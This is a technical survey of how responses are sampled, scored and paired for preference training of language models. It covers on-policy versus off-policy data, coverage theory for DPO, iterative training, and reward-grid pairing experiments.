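Before pairing responses, the designer chooses the model that writes them, the sampling temperature, the number per prompt and whether to include responses from elsewhere. Most developers sample from the model they are about to train, which gives on-policy responses. Off-policy responses come from people, public datasets or other models. Sometimes the designer deliberately uses a weaker model to supply the rejected responses. Some studies also use "off-policy" for responses that the same model wrote earlier in training. Results under the two meanings are hard to compare, because a model's earlier responses differ much less from its current output than responses from other sources do.

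The temperature controls how varied the responses are. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the less likely one drops to 4 per cent at a temperature of 0.7 and rises to 19 per cent at 1.5. These changes compound over hundreds of tokens, so a low temperature produces near-copies and a high one produces more variety but also more mistakes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, sampled two responses per prompt at 0.9 for a summarisation test. According to Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic added variety by comparing responses from versions of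 Claude saved at different points in training, and Meta also varied the temperature for Llama 2.

### Coverage

Coverage is how far the generated responses include those that a good policy would write. In its simplest form, it concerns the support of the sampler $\mu$, which is the set of responses that $\mu$ can produce at all. The sampler covers a target policy $\pi$ if its support includes every response that $\pi$ can produce. But language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so a stricter measure is more useful, the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

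$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Other studies use the word to mean either how well the responses spread over the reward scale or a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix.

Suppose the sampler generates a particular good response with probability 0.001. A pool of $n$ responses contains it with probability $1-0.999^n$, which is 0.5 per cent for a pool of 5, 18 per cent for 200 and about 50 per cent for 700. If the target policy generates this response with probability 0.5, $C$ is at least 500.

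A larger pool helps only if there is a way to select the good response from it. A random pair from the pool includes that response 0.2 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the pool. If a reward model selects the best of 200 responses, and this response is the best the sampler can write, it enters the pair 18 per cent of the time. The ratio for this response then falls from 500 to about 2.8.

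The ratio can be far larger than 500, because the best policy reweights the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$. Xiong and colleagues show this with rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference policy and keeps a subset that follows the best policy. If a typical response has a reward 1 lower than the best one and $\beta=0.1$, the method keeps about one draw in 22,000. They suggest moving through a series of intermediate policies with decreasing values of $\beta$. With 11 steps, each step keeps about 40 per cent of the draws.

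### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs more coverage than online reinforcement learning, which samples new responses from the policy throughout training. They assume that the labelled pairs come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stays below a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy $\pi$. Partial coverage requires a bound, $C_{\text{KL}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy, then the shortfall in the regularised objective $J$ is at most of the order of

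$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for online reinforcement learning}$$

$C_{\text{KL}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be much smaller. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee at all.

The proof uses three responses, one of which the reference policy never generates. For example, suppose the reference policy generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each, and the best policy for $\beta=1$ gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A policy with probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 also makes $y_1$ four times as likely as $y_2$. Its implicit rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both about 0.1 lower than the best policy's, but the difference between them is the same, so its DPO loss is also the same. However, it sometimes generates $y_3$, which has zero probability under the reference policy,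 so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

The loss does not limit this shift. Probabilities of 0.008, 0.002 and 0.99 would fit the labels equally well. More generally, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that a policy that minimises the DPO loss remains a minimiser if one multiplies the probabilities of all the sampled responses to a prompt by the same factor and spreads the remaining probability over the unsampled ones in any way. Song and colleagues show that IPO has the same weakness.

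Online reinforcement learning avoids this because it computes the penalty on the policy's own responses, so a policy that starts to write $y_3$ incurs the penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's average score can exceed the reference policy's by at most $2R$. If the penalty were larger than this gain, the reference policy would be better, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le 2R/\beta$. The argument fails if the scores have no limit, which is why Song and colleagues assume one. Developers often clip or normalise scores anyway.

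These are worst-case results. Song and colleagues limited summaries to 53 tokens in one of their tests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ texts of that length, so at least one has a reference probability of $10^{-249}$ or less. A policy that always wrote that text would have a ratio of at least $10^{249}$, so global coverage can't hold with a useful constant if the policy can be any distribution over texts. Partial coverage can also require a large constant. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound allows a KL divergence of 20, and a policy that far from the reference could write one response half the time with a ratio of roughly $e^{40}$.

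Song and colleagues then add the missing penalty to DPO, in a method called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, the policy generates new responses to some of the prompts, and HyPO uses them to estimate the KL divergence. These responses need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by GPT-4, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a win rate of 46.4 per cent with HyPO and 42.2 per cent with DPO, and its KL divergence was 27 with HyPO and 45 with DPO. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate was 50.5 per cent with HyPO and 44.4 per cent with DPO, and the KL divergence was 49 and 69 respectively.

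They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 26.0 per cent before training, 28.4 per cent with DPO and 30.7 per cent with HyPO. HyPO still did worse than PPO on the summaries, so the penalty accounts for only part of the advantage of online reinforcement learning. Unlabelled responses can keep the policy from drifting, but they don't show which response is better.

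### What happens to responses that nobody sampled

DPO's gradient has no term for a response that appears in no pair. Pan and colleagues prove that a gradient step on a tabular policy therefore leaves that response's probability unchanged. In a tabular policy, each response has its own adjustable entry, and a pair changes only the entries of its two responses.

Even in a table, the probability of an unsampled response can change, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.1, the rejected one 0.8 and an unsampled one 0.1. If training raises the log weight of the chosen response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1, the unsampled response rises to 0.15 after rescaling. If the chosen response had started at 0.8 and the rejected one at 0.1, the unsampled response would have fallen to 0.04. Neither change depends on the unsampled response's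 quality. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 500 separate responses, half of them in the data, DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though the data contained no information about their rewards.

A neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on a comparison between two of them also changes the probabilities of others. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, $y_2$ lies exactly halfway between $y_1$ and $y_3$ in the features that the policy uses, and all three start with a probability of 33 per cent. The labels compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and show that $y_2$ is better by 1. Because $y_2$ is at the midpoint, the policy must then treat $y_3$ as better than $y_2$ by another 1. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities become 9, 24 and 67 per cent, so both labelled responses lose probability and the unlabelled one gains. This helps if $y_3$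 really is the best response, but if the three are a short, a medium and a very long answer, the policy may have learned to write needlessly long answers.

Kim, Bai and colleagues found similar effects in a language model. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response and a response with a similar meaning both became more likely, while unrelated ones hardly changed. After a step on the whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to training on one response also changing the probability of similar ones. So the theorem is a good reason to sample strong responses, but it doesn't predict how likely a language model is to produce responses it wasn't trained on.

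### Theory on better samplers

Several theoretical arguments support changing the sampler, but they don't all agree. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how quickly DPO converges with a tabular policy and exact gradients. If all pairs are equally common and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in any implicit reward gap is at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ steps. Mixing in pairs that tend to match a good response with a bad one makes convergence quadratic, so each step roughly squares the error once it is small.

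The reason is the shape of the logistic function. Its slope $\sigma'(d)$ gets smaller as the reward gap $d$ grows, so the same error in the gap produces a weaker gradient for a lopsided pair. The mixture gives each pair a total weight of

$$e^{d}+2+e^{-d} = \frac{1}{\sigma'(d)}$$

which cancels the effect. Since nobody knows the true rewards, a practical sampler has to use the implicit rewards instead. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) analyses training on one sampled pair at a time, and puts the same factor of $1/\sigma'$ into the learning rate. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues can guarantee only a linear rate, down to the level of the noise. Their practical sampler improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4 per cent on one dataset and 5.4 per cent on another.

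In this analysis, on-policy DPO and ordinary DPO both correspond to the uniform sampler, so neither converges at a faster rate. Kim, Yun and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they count labels. With exact gradients, it costs nothing that good responses are rare. With a limited number of labels, it costs a lot. They prove that a learner whose pairs all come from the initial policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to bring its parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the best ones, where $C$ is a coverage constant based on features of the responses. On-policy DPO, which samples new pairs after each update, needs on the order of

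$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $R$ limits how far the best parameters can lie from the initial ones. If we ignore constants and smaller factors, $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ give 100,000 labels for the fixed sampler and about 3,900 for the on-policy one. Each update brings the policy closer to the best one, so its next responses are more informative. The first batch still needs about $C$ labels, however, and the proof assumes a simple class of policies that includes the best one. A variant that draws half its responses from a fixed, specially designed distribution needs only two rounds and does not depend on $C$.

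Kim, Bai and colleagues examine best-of-$K$ sampling, in which one response of each pair is the best of $K$ draws and the other is a fresh draw. In their simplified model, a response is a single number drawn from a normal distribution, and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target. The information a pair gives about the policy's mean is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon^2]+1$, where $\epsilon$ is the best draw's distance from that mean in standard deviations. This expression equals 2 when both responses are ordinary draws.

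If the policy is far from the target, the best draw is the one furthest in the target's direction, and the value is 2.8 for $K=5$ and 3.7 for $K=10$. If the policy is centred on the target, the best of five draws lies close to the mean, and the value drops to about 1.1. In this model, best-of-five pairs therefore carry 40 per cent more information than ordinary pairs when the policy is poor, but only about half as much information as ordinary pairs when it is good.

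### Sampling again as the model improves

Iterative DPO alternates between training and generating new responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses come from many models. They first replaced the chosen responses with the samples that a reward model scored highest from the model before DPO. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original pairs 52.7 per cent of the time. They then sampled from the new policy and trained it further. This second policy beat the first 52.1 per cent of the time and the one trained on the original pairs 58.6 per cent of the time. It also had an extra round of training, so better samples may not explain the whole gain.

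Kim, Yun and colleagues compared new and reused pairs more closely. They trained a summarisation model with 1.4 billion parameters either on new pairs in each of five rounds or five times on the pairs from the first round. The model kept improving with new pairs, but with the old ones it levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 32.0 per cent before training and 41.3 per cent after three passes of off-policy DPO. On-policy DPO reached 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 per cent after successive rounds. New pairs also need new labels, which here came from a reward model.

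The choice of reference policy also matters when there are several rounds. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the exponents add up, so three rounds with $\beta=0.3$ have the same optimum as one round with $\beta=0.1$. With enough rounds, the policy would produce only the highest-scoring response. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by keeping the initial model as the reference throughout.

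### On-policy or off-policy responses

Pan and colleagues took pairs from existing datasets and models and added rejected responses written by the model in training. A 10 per cent share of this on-policy data raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent when they were poor. A 20 per cent share did no better (39.2 and 27.4 per cent). With good chosen responses, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems also rose, from 80.8 to 82.2 per cent, but the score on a test of truthfulness fell from 58.6 to 56.7 per cent.

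They also consider the extreme case, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes every rejected one. For small $\beta$, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the gradient is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is zero for any policy, because a policy's probabilities always sum to one. This leaves ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses, plus a small KL penalty. In the paper's tests, this form of DPO and supervised training had similar win rates, at 37.6 and 35.8 per cent on UltraFeedback and 19.0 and 18.7 per cent on a smaller dataset.

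Some studies find that a model gains little from training on another model's responses. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. With responses from aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and sometimes got slightly worse. *CroCo* attributes this to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but aya-3B is a much smaller model, so this comparison alone can't separate the effects of source and quality.

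*P²-DPO* (2026), which deals with models that read images, argues that the gradient vanishes if the reference policy would almost never write the chosen response. This can't be true at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of one half. But the weight can fall long before the policy is likely to write such a response. Suppose the chosen response starts with a probability of $e^{-300}$ and $\beta=0.1$. If training raises this to $e^{-260}$ and the rejected response's probability doesn't change, the implicit reward gap is 4 and the weight is 0.02. The pair then has little further effect on training, although the policy will still almost never produce the chosen response.

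*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against a general preference for on-policy data. The researchers trained several models on either UltraFeedback's responses or the models' own, and used the same preference model to label both sets. The table shows length-controlled win rates in per cent. The last column shows how often the model's own responses beat UltraFeedback's before the round began.

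| Model at the start of the round | Before | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs | Own responses win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40 |
| Zephyr 7B after an off-policy round | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 66 |
| Zephyr 7B after an on-policy round | 13.7 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 58 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35 |

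On-policy pairs were better for Llama 3, which had already been trained extensively on instructions. They were worse for the weaker models and harmed Phi-2 and Qwen. Zephyr did best with an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one. These differences between models may explain why Kim, Yun and colleagues, who also used Llama 3 8B Instruct, found such steady gains from on-policy data.

Sun and colleagues think that a weak model first needs varied responses, because its own rarely include good ones, and that quality matters more later. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these raised the win rate to only 13.5 per cent, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did. After an off-policy round, the Llama 3 responses raised it to 29.3 per cent, much more than a second round of UltraFeedback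 did. The Llama 3 and UltraFeedback responses may also differ in other ways, and the experiment covers only one model.

They suggest having the preference model compare the model's own responses with the outside ones before each round, and training on whichever set wins more often. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap like Zephyr's initial 40 per cent. This check picks the better set in five of the six rows above. It fails for Zephyr after an on-policy round, where the model's own responses won 58 per cent of the comparisons but the outside ones led to more improvement.

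## Placing responses on a reward grid and pairing the grid points

After scoring a pool of responses, a developer must choose which two to pair. The usual choice is max-min pairing, which takes the best and worst of $N$ responses. *West-of-N* (2024) trained reward models on such pairs, with gains comparable to those from adding more human labels. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) still used this method to build its DPO data. Max-min pairing works well with five candidates, but Xiao and colleagues found that it works less well with hundreds, so they tested which other positions on the reward scale make better pairs.

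### How far out the extremes lie

Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ responses then has an expected score of $\mu + a_n\sigma$, where

$$a_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the distribution below $z$. The best response's quantile, $u=\Phi(z)$, has density $nu^{n-1}$, which gives the factor $n\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}$. By symmetry, the worst response has an expected score of $\mu - a_n\sigma$, so the expected gap between the two is $2a_n\sigma$. Xiao and colleagues use the approximation $a_n \approx \sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is too high for pools of this size. The last column of the table shows the length-controlled win rate, in per cent, of Llama 3 8B Instruct after they trained it on max-min pairs.

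| Pool size $n$ | $a_n$ | $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ | Expected gap, in $\sigma$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.1 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 2.3 | 45.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 3.7 | 46.9 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 2.86 | 4.6 | 43.0 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 5.5 | 43.1 |
| 400 | 2.97 | 3.46 | 5.9 | 42.0 |

The win rate was 23.8 per cent before training. Going from two candidates to five raised it a great deal and also helped the other three models in the study. Beyond 20 candidates, the win rate fell by about 4 points and then hardly changed. One of the other models, Mistral 7B Instruct, improved slightly before declining, and the remaining two showed no steady gain from larger pools.

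The decline doesn't seem to be limited to DPO. With SimPO, a variant that uses no reference policy, Xiao and colleagues report a win rate of 53.7 per cent for five candidates and 44.6 per cent for 400, but they took the first figure from SimPO's developers and produced the second themselves. Those developers also reported 48.2 per cent for DPO with five candidates, 3 points more than Xiao and colleagues obtained, so part of the drop for SimPO may come from differences between the two teams' training runs.

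*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varied the number of on-policy responses in small pools from one to seven, with GPT-4o as the judge, and found win rates between 43.9 and 46.0 per cent with no trend. The number of training pairs also rose, from about 6,700 with one response to about 68,800 with seven, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of pool size.

### The seven-point experiment

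To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues went through the following steps:

1. They took four models: the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the base versions of both after fine-tuning on a set of conversations.
2. They sampled 200 responses from each model to every prompt, using prompts from UltraFeedback and a temperature of 0.8, and scored them with a public reward model called ArmoRM.
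3. For each prompt, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the 200 scores. They then picked the responses closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, along with the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring responses.
4. They formed all 21 possible pairs of these seven points, always with the higher-scoring response as chosen. Each type of pair became a separate dataset.
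5. They trained one model with DPO on each dataset, which made 84 models in all, and tested them on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.

They then repeated 11 of the pair types for Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 responses per prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates in per cent. The gaps, in standard deviations, are those expected under a normal distribution.

| Rejected response | Win rate, maximum chosen | Gap | Win rate, $\mu+2\sigma$ chosen | Gap |
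|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0 | 5.9 | 39.4 | 5.0 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 5.0 | 50.7 | 4.0 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3 | 4.0 | 48.4 | 3.0 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 3.0 | 46.8 | 2.0 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3 | 2.0 | 35.2 | 1.0 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4 | 1.0 | | |

Even the worst of these models beat the untrained one. (The paper's table for this run lists 16.6 per cent for the untrained model, but that figure belongs to the base version of Llama after training on five candidates.)

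Xiao and colleagues conclude that choosing the rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$ is crucial, but their results better support two weaker claims. One is that very small reward gaps are bad, since the win rate drops to 28.4 and 35.2 per cent when the responses are one standard deviation apart. The other is that the minimum of a large pool makes a poor rejected response. Moving the rejected response from the minimum to $\mu-2\sigma$ raises the win rate by 7 points when the chosen response is the maximum, and by 11 points when it is at $\mu+2\sigma$.

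There is little sign that $\mu-2\sigma$ is special. The five pairs that avoid the minimum and have a gap of about three standard deviations or more all have win rates between 48.2 and 50.7 per cent. The best of them, $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$, scored only 48.2 per cent in the run with 200 responses per prompt. This 2.5-point difference between runs is as large as the whole spread among the five pairs, and it is probably mostly noise, because the larger pool barely changes where the two points lie. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and the sampling of 805 test prompts by itself gives a standard error of up to about 1.8 points.

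The table doesn't show whether a pair works because its chosen response is good or because its reward gap is large, since moving either response on the grid changes the gap.

### Where the grid points fall in a pool

Under a normal distribution, 2.3 per cent of responses score below $\mu-2\sigma$, or about 4.6 out of 200, so the response closest to this point is roughly the fifth-lowest in the pool. Only 0.13 per cent score below $\mu-3\sigma$, an average of 0.3 out of 200. In the 76 per cent of pools with no response below $\mu-3\sigma$, the closest response to that point is the minimum. The same is true for $\mu-4\sigma$ in more than 99 per cent of pools.

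This also explains why Xiao and colleagues found that grid points added at three and four standard deviations performed much like the extremes. With the maximum as the chosen response, the win rate was 43.1 per cent when the rejected response was the minimum, 43.6 for $\mu-4\sigma$, 44.1 for $\mu-3\sigma$ and 48.1 for $\mu-2\sigma$. They take this as a sign that two standard deviations cover enough of the range. But the new datasets must have consisted largely of the same pairs as the old max-min dataset. We therefore learn little from them about the second-, third- and fourth-lowest responses, and don't know how far above the minimum the rejected response has to be.

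The experiment led to a practical rule, which is to use the best of all $n$ responses as the chosen response and the worst of five random ones as the rejected response. Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five as a proxy for $\mu-2\sigma$, but its expected score is only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The score falls below $\mu-2\sigma$ in 11 per cent of cases and lies between $\mu-1.6\sigma$ and $\mu-0.7\sigma$ in half of them. The worst of about 27 responses would average $\mu-2\sigma$.

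The rule still works. As $n$ grew from 5 to 200, performance improved in all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, Skywork, performance rose and then levelled off. These results fit the table, where any rejected response between $\mu-2\sigma$ and $\mu$ works about equally well when paired with the maximum-reward response. A designer can therefore generate many candidates to find a good chosen response without needing a particular rejected one.

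### Does the loss saturate?

Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of max-min pairing to the size of the score gap between the paired responses. They put this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function. As the pool of responses grows, the gap widens and the loss flattens. The learning signal then fades, and the model overfits to outliers.

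The problem with this argument is that the scores don't appear in the DPO loss. They determine only which response is chosen, and every pair starts with the same weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also notes. Multiplying all the scores by ten would make the expression in the argument much flatter, but it wouldn't change the pairs on the grid, and so wouldn't change the training.

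The grid results don't fit the explanation either. If the scores are symmetric, pairing the maximum with $\mu-2\sigma$ gives the same gap as pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with the minimum, but the win rates are 49.1 and 39.4 per cent respectively. Skewed scores would make these gaps unequal. But whatever the shape of the distribution, the gap between the maximum and the minimum is at least as large as the gap between $\mu+2\sigma$ and the minimum, and the pair with the larger gap did slightly better. Using the minimum seems to lower the win rate, rather than the size of the gap.

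A modified version of the argument is more plausible. If the lowest-scoring response is obviously broken, the policy can quickly learn to tell it from the chosen one, and the pair's weight falls before the policy has learned anything about the difference between a good answer and an ordinary one. Max-min pairs did produce the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss the team tracked. However, with $\beta=0.01$, the value used for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the weight falls to 0.02 only after the log probability of the chosen response has risen by 400 relative to that of the rejected one. That is a large change, though possible for responses of several hundred tokens.

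*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) reports a similar result from a medical question-answering test in which the rejected responses were wrong answers picked at random. The DPO loss fell to 0.07 for Phi-3-mini and 0.03 for Qwen2.5 7B, and their accuracy was 8 and 14 points lower than after supervised training alone. Llama 3.2 3B, which started with less medical knowledge, gained 7 points from the same kind of data. Easy pairs may therefore harm a strong model more than a weak one, although a random wrong answer is not the same as the worst of 400 responses.

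If this is the mechanism, limiting the influence of the rejected response should help. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes a bounded loss that does this and reports better results than DPO on several datasets. Training with this loss on max-min pairs from pools of 5 and 400 would test the mechanism, because the decline should shrink or disappear if the explanation is right.

### Or do extreme scores select mistakes?

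The alternative explanation is that a large pool contains more responses that the reward model badly misjudges, and max-min pairing selects them. Ordinary scoring noise is not enough to produce this effect. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error, and each accounts for half of the score's variance. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score, a response that scores $k\sigma$ below the mean has an expected true reward $k\sigma/2$ below the mean. The lowest-scoring of 400 responses scores about $3\sigma$ below the mean, so its expected true reward is $1.5\sigma$ below, compared with $1.0\sigma$ below for the response at $\mu-2\sigma$. The minimum is therefore still worse on average.

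By the same calculation, the label picks the worse response 24 per cent of the time when the two responses are at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu+\sigma$, and about once in 75,000 pairs when they are the maximum and minimum of 400. This label noise may help explain why small gaps do badly, but judged by label noise alone, max-min pairing would be the safest choice.

Rare but serious scoring errors have a different effect. Suppose that one response in 200 gets a very low score for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as an unusual format. The share of pools that contain at least one such response is 2 per cent for 5 candidates, 10 per cent for 20, 26 per cent for 60 and 87 per cent for 400. In those pools, max-min pairing uses a response that may be good as the rejected one. A response near $\mu-2\sigma$ is much less likely to be one of these errors, and so is the worst of five. This would account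 for most of what Xiao and colleagues found. But the same results could come from broken responses that occur at the same rate, which the reward model scores correctly and from which the policy learns little, and win rates alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Direct evidence shows that selecting responses by reward finds a reward model's mistakes, but this evidence concerns the top of the ranking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that picking the highest-scoring of $n$ responses can eventually reduce true quality as $n$ grows, as measured by a separate "gold" reward model that stands in for people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used three reward models to select the best of up to 405 responses. Of the three, the standard Bradley-Terry model gave its own selections the highest scores, but the gold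 model scored those selections lowest.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and looked for the pool size that gave the best result with each model. The best achievable gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer who wants to select safely from much larger pools may need many times more labels.

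*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) suggests how such mistakes arise. It examined problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 responses each, and found that correct answers scored higher on average but that the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. For example, suppose the scores of correct answers have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of incorrect answers have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If both are equally common, correct answers outnumber incorrect ones by about two to one at a score of 1, but incorrect answers are more than three times as common at a score of 4. At very low scores, nearly all answers are incorrect, so rejecting a response for such a score would rarely be a mistake.

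Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested the effect on training. They used an automatic checker to find correct solutions to mathematics problems and then had human experts review the solutions that it accepted. Where two attempts were enough to get both an accepted and a failed solution, 28 per cent of the accepted ones were wrong. This rose to 35 per cent for three or four attempts and 49 per cent for five to eight. If a model solves a problem with probability $\alpha$ and the checker accepts a wrong solution with probability $\epsilon$, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

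$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$, this is 5 per cent when the model succeeds in half its attempts and 49 per cent when it succeeds in one in 20. Larger pools include more hard problems, and therefore more false solutions.

When Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 21.7 for pools of 2 and 20.7 for pools of 16, even though the larger pools supplied three times as many training pairs. The rejected response was a random failure rather than the worst one, so choosing the minimum can't explain the lower score. They also prove that a policy must move further from its starting point to learn a solution it rarely finds, which could make training harder even with a perfect checker.

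In the grid experiment, by contrast, using the highest-reward response of 400 did no obvious harm. Paired with $\mu-2\sigma$, it scored 49.1 per cent, close to the 50.7 per cent for $\mu+2\sigma$. The harm came from responses at the bottom of the ranking, whereas these studies examined selection from the top.

People, or a second reward model, could check this directly by comparing the lowest-scoring of 400 responses with the one near $\mu-2\sigma$ for a few hundred prompts. If they often preferred the lowest-scoring response, the reward model's mistakes would be the likely cause. If they almost always found it broken, the pairs would be too easy.

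Large score gaps between paired responses don't always hurt results. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), pairs with the largest gaps gave better average results than pairs with smaller or random gaps.

### Does the comparison graph become too thin?

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) uses a comparison graph, in which the points are responses and the edges are the pairs that someone compared. Max-min pairing, which compares the best and worst responses in a pool, concentrates on a single edge as the pool grows. A response of median quality enters the pair 12.5 per cent of the time in a pool of 5, but almost never in a pool of 20. Larger pools therefore make the order of each pair easier to learn, but leave the middle of the quality range unexplored.

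In a simulation with a related design, where the rejected response is an independent draw, pairs from pools of 8 gave accuracy up to 10 points lower than pairs from pools of 2 once there were 131,072 pairs. With UltraFeedback prompts and a real reward model, larger pools did not lower accuracy, and 2,048 pairs from pools of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from pools of 2.

A thin graph is also unlikely to explain the decline that Xiao and colleagues found, since pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ leaves out the middle of the range too, yet it had the highest win rate in the table.

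### Standard deviations, quantiles and ranks

A designer can also define grid points by quantile, such as the response at the 2nd percentile, or by rank, such as the fifth-lowest response. The two are nearly the same in a pool of fixed size, but they differ when the pool grows, because the $k$-th lowest of $n$ responses lies on average at quantile $k/(n+1)$. The minimum is at the 17th percentile in a pool of 5 and at the 0.25th in a pool of 400. Max-min pairing selects responses by rank, so the quantiles it pairs change with the size of the pool.

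Xiao and colleagues chose standard deviations because scores are often skewed or clustered, so responses far apart in rank can have almost the same score. Their grid controls the score gap between paired responses better than ranks do, but only relative to the spread of scores for each prompt. If $\sigma$ is 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the better response in a pair at $\mu\pm2\sigma$ wins 98 per cent of the time. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, because the answers to a simple question are much alike, it wins only 60 per cent of the time.

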